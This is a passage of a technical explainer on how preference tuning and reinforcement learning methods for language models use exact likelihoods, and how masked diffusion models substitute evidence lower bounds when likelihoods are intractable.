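# How alignment methods depend on exact likelihoods, and what changes for models that lack them

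## How models assign probabilities to text, and which models cannot

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and generates new text by sampling from those probabilities. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A text's likelihood under a model is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Even a short paragraph has a tiny likelihood, so researchers nearly always use the natural logarithm of the likelihood, called the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is negative, and it is closer to zero for more likely texts.

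Developers use this number both to check how well a model fits its training data and to align the model, which means making it behave as they and its users intend. Many alignment methods compare the likelihood of a good answer with that of a bad one, or the likelihood of one answer before and after a round of training. Most of these methods were developed when likelihoods could be computed exactly and efficiently for nearly every language model. Some newer kinds of model write good text, but the way they generate it leaves no efficient way to compute how probable that text was.

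### One token at a time

Most large language models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time, from left to right, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. For a text x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the chain rule of probability splits the likelihood into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

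The chain rule is exact, and the network already outputs every term in it, since at each position it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a toy language with the tokens A and B, if a model gives A a probability of 0.5 as the first token and B a probability of 0.9 after an A, then the text AB has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

Scoring a text in this way is much faster than writing it. When a model writes, it must settle each token before it can compute the next. When the text already exists, the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can process every position in parallel, while a mask blocks each position from the tokens that come later. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, credits this parallel training with much of the success of autoregressive models. Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Diffusion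 Models*, point out that computing the likelihood takes a single network call, while sampling takes as many calls as there are variables to generate. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes one pass to score and 1,000 to write.

### Masked diffusion

A diffusion language model starts from a block of noise and removes the noise over several steps until text is left. The idea comes from image generation, where the noise is random variation in the pixels. Early text versions similarly added numerical noise to the vectors that represented tokens, but most later work applies noise to the tokens themselves, as *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. In masked diffusion, which most of the open models use, the noise is a special mask token that replaces the original token.

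Each training step takes a sentence from the training data, draws a masking rate λ at random between 0 and 1, and masks each token with probability λ. At a rate of 0.5, "the cat sat on the mat" might become "the ___ sat ___ ___ mat". A network called the denoiser takes the masked sentence and outputs, for every blank, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training then raises the probabilities of the original tokens. Because λ ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, the same denoiser learns both to fill a single blank and to start from a fully masked sentence.

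To generate text, the model starts with a sequence made up entirely of masks. At each step the sampler, the procedure that turns the denoiser's predictions into an output, picks one or more masked positions and draws a token for each from the denoiser's distribution. Those tokens stay fixed, and the denoiser runs again on the updated sequence. This repeats until no masks are left.

These models are fast because one pass of the denoiser makes a prediction for every blank, which lets the sampler fill several positions per step. But the sampler draws the tokens within a step independently, so where two blanks could hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles", it may write "New Angeles".

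An autoregressive model can write AB in only one way. A masked diffusion model can fill in the A and then the B, or the B and then the A, or both in one step, and all of these runs end in the same text. The likelihood of the text is the total probability of ending there, so it has to count every run σ that does:

p(x) = Σ p(x, σ), summed over all denoising runs σ that end in x

Each term is a trajectory likelihood, the probability of one complete run with its choices of positions and tokens. A single term is easy to compute, but the number of terms makes the full sum difficult. Even at one token per step, a text of ten tokens has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a text of a hundred has more than 10^157. Runs that fill several positions at once add more terms. Little computation can be reused between terms, because the denoiser's prediction for one position depends on which other tokens are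 already visible. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that each order therefore needs its own series of passes.

### The evidence lower bound

Suppose that the sampler fills one position at a time in random order, and that the denoiser gives the following probabilities for AB:

| Order | First prediction | Second prediction | Likelihood along this order | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
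| Left position first | A: 0.5 | B next to A: 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.799 |
| Right position first | B: 0.5 | A next to B: 0.1 | 0.05 | −2.996 |

Both orders are equally probable, so the likelihood of AB is the average of 0.45 and 0.05, which is 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.386. A text of a hundred tokens has too many orders to compute this average exactly. Averaging over a few random orders and taking the logarithm gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the logarithm falls more when the sampled average is too low than it rises when the sampled average is too high by the same amount.

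The usual answer is to accept a number that is too low, provided that its meaning is clear. Take the logarithm along each order first, and average afterwards:

ELBO(x) = average over orders σ of log p(x | σ) ≤ log p(x)

This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO ("evidence" is an older statistical name for a likelihood that sums over something hidden, here the order). The bound holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, which is Jensen's inequality. Hoogeboom and colleagues set out this derivation for models that generate in random order. The bound is practical because a single randomly drawn order gives an unbiased estimate of it. For AB, the ELBO is the mean of −0.799 and −2.996, which is −1.897. The gap, meaning the log-likelihood minus the ELBO, is 0.511. Converted to probabilities, the bound for AB is 0.15 and the true value is 0.25.

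Masked diffusion models also train on the ELBO, although the training procedure above never follows an order from start to finish. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved that the two come to the same thing. Their simplified training objective amounts to

ELBO(x) = average over λ and random masks of (1/λ) × Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), summed over the masked positions i

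and a randomly masked sentence is, in effect, a snapshot of some order part of the way through. For AB this average works out as half the sum of the four log-probabilities in the table, ½ × (log 0.5 + log 0.9 + log 0.5 + log 0.1), or −1.897 again.

Turok and colleagues prove that the bound equals the log-likelihood if and only if p(x | σ) is the same for every order σ. In the table, this probability differs widely between orders, and no single distribution over texts could produce those four numbers. If A comes first with probability 0.5 and B follows it with probability 0.9, then AB has probability 0.45. A denoiser that gives B a probability of 0.5 on the right would then have to give A a probability of 0.9 on the left when B is already on the right, but this one gives 0.1.

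A perfectly trained denoiser would respect that constraint, but nothing enforces it in real ones, and Ou and colleagues accept that different orders will generally give inconsistent likelihoods. *PIG* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, explains that a network of finite capacity cannot match the data under every ordering at once. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (2026) describes the same defect at the level of individual predictions, noting that the sampler may fill positions in any order even when the predictions along the way are not jointly compatible.

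*Generative Frontiers* (2026) writes the gap as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For masked diffusion, the first distribution gives every order equal probability, as the bound assumes, and the second gives the probability that each order produced this particular text. A finished AB came from the left-first order with probability 0.9, so the gap is the divergence between an even split and a 90–10 split, which is 0.511. Nobody can simply measure the gap for a long text and add it back, because that would require knowing which orders probably produced the text, which is as hard as computing the original sum. Models with different hidden steps also have different gaps, so a higher ELBO does not always mean a higher likelihood.

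*TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the ELBO and the exact likelihood for a model that writes text in blocks of four tokens. The blocks run left to right, but the tokens inside each block come in random order, so the exact calculation sums over only 24 orders per block. Results are reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, for which lower is better. On a collection of web pages, the exact perplexity was 18.46, while the ELBO gave 21.36. A comparable autoregressive model scored 17.54, so the ELBO alone would have put the diffusion model 3.8 points behind instead of 0.9.

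The gap in that experiment is only about 0.15 per token in logarithms, but at the same rate it would reach roughly 29 over a 200-token answer. For blocks of eight tokens, which have 40,320 possible orders, Ivanov and colleagues sampled orders and added an upper bound of their own. This placed the true perplexity between about 18.7 and 19.2, still well below the ELBO's 22.2.

The same experiments show that the model writes worse text when it fills positions in parallel. When the sampler filled all four positions of a block in a single step, the perplexity rose to 97.78. A single step allows only one possible run, so this figure is exact and estimation error can't explain the increase.

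### One denoiser, many distributions

The ELBO as defined above describes a sampler that fills positions at random, but the large open models seldom do that. Most follow a fixed rule, such as filling the position where the denoiser's top prediction has the highest probability. Turok and colleagues use the fact that a fixed rule leaves only one possible run for any given text, which reduces the enormous sum over runs to a single term. They compute this term exactly by replaying the generation, putting in the true token at every step where the sampler would have drawn one, and adding up the log-probabilities.

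It is exact only for that rule. With the denoiser in the table, a sampler that always starts on the left gives AB a likelihood of 0.45, one that always starts on the right gives it 0.05, and a random one gives it 0.25. So "the likelihood under the model" is defined only once the sampler is specified. The choice of estimate can also change important conclusions. Earlier work, using the ELBO, found that masked diffusion needs about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues scored the same trained networks exactly, with left-to-right filling, and got a factor of about 9.

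Replaying takes one pass per step, and so up to one pass per token, whereas an autoregressive model needs a single pass for the whole text. Replaying also does not work for samplers that choose positions partly at random or change tokens they have already placed. For those samplers, the probability of a text is again a sum over the runs that could produce it.

### Scores and energies

For images and other continuous data, diffusion models commonly learn a score, the gradient ∇ₓ log p(x), which gives the direction in which log p(x) rises fastest. The score shows how to change x to make it more probable, but not how probable x is. Text has no such gradient because tokens are discrete, with no small steps between them. The counterpart for text is the set of ratios p(y)/p(x), one for each text y that differs from x in a single token.

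Ou and colleagues showed that in masked diffusion, the ratio between the probability of a text with one position filled in and that of the same text with the position still masked equals the probability of the token given the visible text, multiplied by (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the masking rate. At a masking rate of one half, this factor is 1, so the toy denoiser's estimated score for placing A beside a visible B is 0.1.

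An energy-based model works differently again. It gives each complete text x a single number E(x), its energy, and lower energy means higher probability. To get an actual probability one has to divide by a total:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(y)), summed over all possible texts y

Z is the partition function. The toy language has four texts of two tokens. If AB has energy 0, AA and BB have energy 1, and BA has energy 2, then Z is 1 + 0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.871, and AB has a probability of 0.53. At realistic sizes, the sum is infeasible to compute. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent Google model with blocks of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of about 262,000, which gives about 10^1,387 possible blocks.

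The partition function Z cancels when comparing the probabilities of two texts under the same model. For example, AB is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as BA, whatever the value of Z. The score does not include Z either, because Z does not depend on x. But Z does not cancel when comparing the probability of one text under two different models, because each model has its own Z.

### Diffusion language models in use in 2026

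Companies now sell and release diffusion language models, mainly for their speed. Inception's Mercury models are the clearest commercial case. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* (8 September 2026) reports that dozens of enterprises use Mercury in production, for work such as search, voice agents and coding assistants. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* (19 October 2026) introduced Mercury 3, which writes more than 1,000 tokens per second and matches or beats fast autoregressive models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks.

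The LLaDA models are masked diffusion models from China, and much of the research on likelihoods uses the eight-billion-parameter version. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the design up to 100 billion parameters at Ant Group, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (August 2026) added a 30-billion-parameter version. Other current systems include Gemini Diffusion, Seed Diffusion and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion.

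*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's open-weights model of the same name on 10 June. Google made the model by further training an existing autoregressive model. It generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, refining each block in about 12 passes on average before moving on to the next. Its noise consists of random tokens from the vocabulary instead of masks. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, this lets the sampler replace a token that no longer fits once the surrounding text has changed, whereas plain masked diffusion locks each token in. It also makes the exact likelihood harder to compute, because the sum over all the runs that could produce a text must now account for every token that might have appeared and been replaced along the way, as well as the order of filling.

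Researchers are also returning to continuous diffusion for text, which adds noise to vectors, after some years of little activity, as Dieleman describes. Its final step rounds each vector to the nearest token, which makes the usual likelihood bounds inexact, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

The same problem also arises outside text, especially in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. They might predict the next frames of a video or the next state of a robot's surroundings after an action. Many world models can generate a plausible future but cannot efficiently compute its probability.

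## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning need from a likelihood

How much the lack of an exact likelihood matters depends on how the training method uses likelihoods. Some methods compare two likelihoods, some need only the direction in which to change the network to make an answer more likely, and one common method needs no likelihood.

From here on, x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the likelihood of the answer given the prompt. π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model.

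### Reward and the KL penalty

Preference tuning usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward r(x, y), the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.

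Reward alone is a poor target. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it has seen, and a language model that chases the reward may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore freeze a copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref, and penalise the new model for moving away from it:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), over answers y drawn from π

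KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], over answers y drawn from π

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into the average of r − β log (π/π_ref). Writing r as β log exp(r/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

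objective = −β × average of log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The expression under the fraction line is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all possible answers, fixes that. With π* as the resulting distribution, the objective becomes

objective = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

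The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model writes the good one with probability 0.2 and the bad one with probability 0.8, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Then Z is 0.2 × e² + 0.8 = 2.278, and the best model writes the good answer with probability 0.649. For real prompts, the partition function Z(x) is a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible to compute.

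### DPO: a difference between two answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids computing Z(x), and also avoids training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the best model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which raters prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a loss that depends on the model being trained, π_θ, and the reference model:

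L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

In the two-answer example, β times the log-ratio is 0.588 for the good answer and −0.412 for the bad one. Neither value equals the answer's reward, but the two values differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

DPO needs four log-likelihoods per training pair, one for each answer under the trained model and the reference model. Its loss depends only on how the difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods changes from one model to the other. An error that shifts both answers by the same amount therefore cancels, as does an error that is the same under both models. If the language model is energy-based, its own partition function also cancels because it is the same for both answers. An error that differs between the answers and also between the models stays in the loss.

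The gradient of the loss shows how DPO uses these numbers:

∇L_DPO = −β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)], where r̂(y) = β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The bracket raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The factor in front starts at one half, when the trained model still equals the reference, and shrinks towards zero once the model favours the preferred answer by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor. Each step therefore depends on the values of the log-likelihoods for its size and on their gradients for its direction.

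### KTO: a log-ratio for one answer

Pairs of answers to the same prompt are expensive to collect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers that carry a label of "good" or "bad". The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired the loss. With ℓ = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], training maximises

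σ(β(ℓ − z₀)) for a good answer, and σ(β(z₀ − ℓ)) for a bad one

with an optional weight on each kind. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. It discourages crude changes: if the model raises the log-ratio of a good answer in a way that also drives up the KL divergence, ℓ − z₀ barely moves.

Estimating z₀ properly would mean sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but it still helps. Removing z₀ lowered scores by 4.0 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. KTO matched or beat DPO on models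 from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

KTO's loss does not subtract the log-ratio of a second answer to the same prompt, so an error specific to one prompt remains. Subtracting z₀ removes an error shared by every log-ratio in the batch, provided that the cut-off at zero does not change z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result, that adding a prompt-specific amount to the reward changes neither the preferences between answers nor the best model, but does change the values that KTO maximises if z₀ stays fixed.

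Large errors in the estimated log-ratio also cause KTO to give examples too little weight, because σ flattens out at both ends. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 2, a good answer with a log-ratio of 5 has a value of 0.57. If the estimate were too low by 30, the value would be 0.06, and the example's gradient would get only about a quarter as much weight.

One weakness of DPO is that the tuned model can favour the minority's choice when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer a to answer b. With enough data, DPO multiplies the reference model's ratio π_ref(a | x)/π_ref(b | x) by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 at the common setting of β = 0.1. If b is more than 58 times as probable as a under the reference model, it remains more probable under the tuned model. A factor of 58 is a difference of only about 4 in log-likelihood, and two answers of a few hundred tokens can easily differ by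 more than that. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that KTO's update raises the probability of a relative to b in this situation, if good and bad examples carry equal weight.

### Policy gradients: only the gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The expected reward for a prompt is Σ π(y | x) r(x, y). Because ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient is an average that training can estimate from samples:

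∇J = average of A(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x), over answers y drawn from π

The advantage A is the reward minus a typical reward for the same prompt. Subtracting this baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

This formula does not use the value of the log-likelihood, so an estimate of log π(y | x) could be wrong by 50 and the update would still be correct, as long as the error did not change with the network's parameters. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of policy gradients on language models to the tractable log-likelihood of autoregressive models, which masked diffusion models lack.

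*DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes most tuning methods in one form, as a coefficient for each token multiplied by the gradient of that token's log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where a model trains on its own correct answers, it is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. In DPO, it comes from the factor in front of the bracket, with a plus sign for the preferred answer and a minus sign for the other. Every method of this form therefore needs the gradient of the log-likelihood, and its other requirements depend on how it computes the coefficient.

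### PPO and GRPO: ratios between old and new

The policy gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the current model, but after one update, the answers already sampled come from a slightly older one. Sampling is slow, so developers would like to make several updates with each batch of answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that doing this with the plain formula often changes the model far too much.

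Their method, PPO, corrects for the age of the samples with an importance ratio. For language models, developers usually compute it for each token:

ρₜ = π_θ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Training then maximises the average of

min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, suppose that a token had probability 0.5 when the model wrote it and has 0.65 now, a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is positive, the objective counts the ratio as 1.2, and raising the probability further gains nothing. If its advantage is negative, the minimum picks the unclipped 1.3, and training continues to push the probability down.

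Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. The best variant that used a KL penalty instead scored 0.74. Clipping removes the incentive to move further from the old model, but it does not limit the ratio or the KL divergence, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. PPO therefore cannot guarantee that the new model stays close to the old one.

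PPO estimates advantages with an additional network, often as large as the language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, removes that network. The model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because each answer is compared only with the others in its group, GRPO often samples many more answers per prompt than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per prompt, and its seven-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That run made only one update per batch of samples, so the old and new models were identical at each update, every ratio was 1, and clipping had no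 effect.

When the ratios do matter, they are sensitive to error. An error of e in a log-ratio multiplies the ratio by exp(e). The range from 0.8 to 1.2 corresponds to log-ratios between −0.22 and 0.18, so an error of 0.2 can determine whether a token contributes to the update. Errors in the log-likelihoods cancel only if the old and new models share them. Ratios for whole answers are even harder to keep within bounds because they are products of token ratios. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the ratio for the whole answer is about 52.

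### The KL penalty: an average

Since the KL divergence is an average of log-ratios over the model's own answers, training can estimate it from the answers it has already sampled. PPO implementations usually subtract β times each token's log-ratio from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* instead adds the penalty directly to the GRPO loss, with the following estimate for each token, where q = π_ref/π_θ:

q − log q − 1

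Suppose the trained model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The log-ratios log (π_θ/π_ref) are 0.693 and −0.405, which average to the true KL divergence of 0.144. The estimates from the GRPO formula are 0.193 and 0.095. They also average to 0.144, but they are closer together and cannot be negative. The formula has a drawback for models whose probabilities are uncertain. It contains the ratio q = π_ref/π_θ as well as its logarithm, so an error in the log-probability affects the estimate exponentially.

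An estimate can also have the right value and the wrong gradient, or the reverse. Half the squared log-ratio averages 0.161 in this example, which is too high, but *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the gradient of this estimate is correct on average when the tokens come from the current model. Differentiating the GRPO formula directly on such tokens gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the divergence in the opposite direction.

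### Distillation and step rewards: token by token

In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model grades every token. The student minimises KL(π_S ‖ π_T), which is the KL penalty with the teacher in the place of the reference model. The chain rule splits this divergence between whole answers into contributions from individual tokens, as *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, and each sampled token then receives the advantage

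Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π_S(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69 and the student learns to write the token more often. This works because, at a given position, the sampled token's log-ratio times the gradient of its log-probability is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the KL divergence, as *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) shows with the product rule.

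The most common version uses only the sampled token. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses it because comparing the full vocabulary at every position would take too much memory during training. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares only the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. All these versions need probabilities from both models at every position, given the same earlier tokens.

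The same breakdown can supply rewards for the separate steps of a long solution. In DPO, β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] acts as an implicit reward for the whole answer. For an autoregressive model, this reward is a sum over tokens, so summing over the tokens in one step gives that step's share. If a three-step solution has log-ratios of 2.0, −3.5 and 0.5, the total is −1.0, and the middle step is what makes it negative. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly describes the distillation signal as a dense reward equal to each token's log-ratio between teacher and student. The alternative is to train a separate reward model that scores each step, which *DeepSeekMath* also tried. That model can score steps without a likelihood, but the policy update still needs one.

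A masked diffusion model offers no such unique breakdown, because each token's probability depends on the order in which the sampler fills the positions.

### What each method requires

The table lists only what each method needs beyond the gradient of the log-likelihood, except in the row for plain policy gradients. The last column lists the errors in an estimated log-likelihood that do no harm.

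| Method | What it takes from the likelihood | Kind of requirement | Errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the other | Difference | Those equal for both answers, or for both models |
| KTO | Log-ratio of one answer, compared with a batch average | Ratio | Those equal across the batch |
| PPO and GRPO | Probability under the new model divided by that under the old | Ratio, usually per token | Those equal for the old and new models |
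| Supervised fine-tuning, plain policy gradients | Direction in which the log-likelihood rises | Gradient | Those that do not change with the parameters |
| KL penalty | Mean log-ratio over the model's own answers | Average | Those that average to zero, if the estimate uses plain log-ratios |
| On-policy distillation | Log-ratio of each token between teacher and student | Token-by-token breakdown | Those equal for both models at that token |
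| Step rewards | Log-ratios added up within each step | Token-by-token breakdown | Those that sum to zero within the step |
| Best-of-N | Nothing | Samples alone | Not applicable |

### Best-of-N: samples alone

Best-of-N does not change the network. The reference model writes N independent answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This selection creates a new distribution over answers, and its distance from the reference model has a known limit:

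KL(best-of-N ‖ π_ref) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by reward. For each answer, u is the share of the reference model's probability that lies at or below it in the ranking. If every single answer is very improbable, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one random sample. The highest of N such values has the density N u^(N−1). Its KL divergence from the even spread is the average of ln(N u^(N−1)) under that density, which equals ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

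The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long treated it as an equality. In the paper's counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, selection can always return the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The bound is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among the N samples. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the bound at N = 16 is too high by at most 0.0005. Beirami and colleagues also offer a tighter estimate for other cases, but it requires the selected answer's likelihood under the reference model.

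The proof of the bound assumes only independent samples and a fixed reward that ranks them, so the bound holds however the model produces its answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the result to continuous outputs, which covers diffusion models for images. Best-of-N is therefore the only method in the table whose KL guarantee applies unchanged to a model without a tractable likelihood.

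Best-of-N sampling takes extra computation each time someone uses the model, and it can move the output only a limited distance from the reference model. Drawing 16 samples takes 16 times as much computation as drawing one. The bound on the divergence from the reference model grows so slowly that it reaches 10 nats only at about 60,000 samples, whereas gradient training can move a model much further. Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected answer can beat a fresh answer from the reference model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16. Some developers train a new model to imitate the selected answers, which removes the extra computation at use. This training needs the gradient of the log-likelihood, and the bound no longer applies to the new model.

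### Where exactness already fails in autoregressive models

*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that the distribution an autoregressive network defines exactly describes both sampling and likelihood. This is true in theory, but in practice the sampler often follows a different distribution from the one that training assumes.

One reason for the mismatch is that many systems deliberately sharpen the network's probabilities by lowering a setting called temperature. Many also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a combined probability such as 0.95 and discards the rest. Rescaling the remaining tokens raises their log-probabilities by up to 0.05 each, which can add up to 10 over a 200-token answer. A text that contains a discarded token has zero probability under the sampler, whatever the network's likelihood for it. Training software can recover the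 exact likelihood by applying the same settings, so correcting this mismatch is mostly a matter of recording them.

Rounding is harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning systems usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both programs use the same weights, but they carry out the arithmetic and round differently. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the instability in such training to this discrepancy, and particularly to BF16, the standard 16-bit number format. BF16 covers a very wide range of magnitudes but uses only 7 bits for precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. The older FP16 format uses 10 bits, and its next number is about 1.001. To compare the two formats, Qi and colleagues switched off top-p sampling, generated answers, and scored them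 again with the training program. The discrepancy grew with the length of the answer and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

The mismatch biases the policy gradient, because the answers come from the serving program's distribution while the log-probabilities come from the training program's. An importance ratio between the two programs can correct this, though existing versions add about 25% overhead to training. Correcting each token separately leaves some bias, while using one ratio for the whole answer is unbiased but very noisy.

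Qi and colleagues compared these remedies on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on them. In BF16, GRPO without a correction peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Token-level corrections reached 82% and 88% before they collapsed too. A whole-answer correction that skips answers with extreme ratios trained stably but slowly and reached 95%. After a switch to FP16, a plain policy gradient with an ordinary importance ratio reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms nearly disappeared. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand as a warning sign, until one program gave some tokens a probability close to 0 and the other gave the same tokens a probability close to 1, although both used identical weights.

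Importance ratios cannot fix what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Training optimizes the parameters for the training program's distribution, but users receive answers from the serving program. Higher numerical precision narrows this gap. Qi and colleagues found that BF16 training also became stable when the serving program used 32-bit numbers, but generation was then nearly three times slower. FP16 did not cause this slowdown in their tests, which included models of 14 billion and 30 billion parameters. They caution that FP16's narrow range could cause overflows in extremely large models, and that developers may move to even less precise formats for speed. A diffusion sampler can create a similar gap if it fills positions in an order that training did not assume.

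## Preference tuning with a lower bound in place of the likelihood

DPO needs four log-likelihoods for every pair of answers, and a masked diffusion model cannot efficiently compute any of them. The simplest workaround is to replace each one with an ELBO. Zhu and colleagues did this for the eight-billion-parameter LLaDA model, using a method they call variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), and named the tuned model LLaDA 1.5. Diffusion-DPO, which *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes, had already made a similar substitution for image models.

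Replacing the log-likelihood with an ELBO introduces two kinds of error. The ELBO is an average over a huge number of random masks, and training estimates it from only a few, which makes the estimate noisy. Even an exact ELBO would be lower than the log-likelihood. More computation reduces the noise but doesn't close this gap.

### Estimating the four ELBOs

Let B_θ(y) be the ELBO of answer y under the model in training, and B_ref(y) the ELBO of the same answer under the reference model, both given the prompt. VRPO computes a preference score

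s = β [B_θ(y_w) − B_ref(y_w)] − β [B_θ(y_l) − B_ref(y_l)]

and minimises −log σ(s), which is DPO's loss with the ELBOs filled in.

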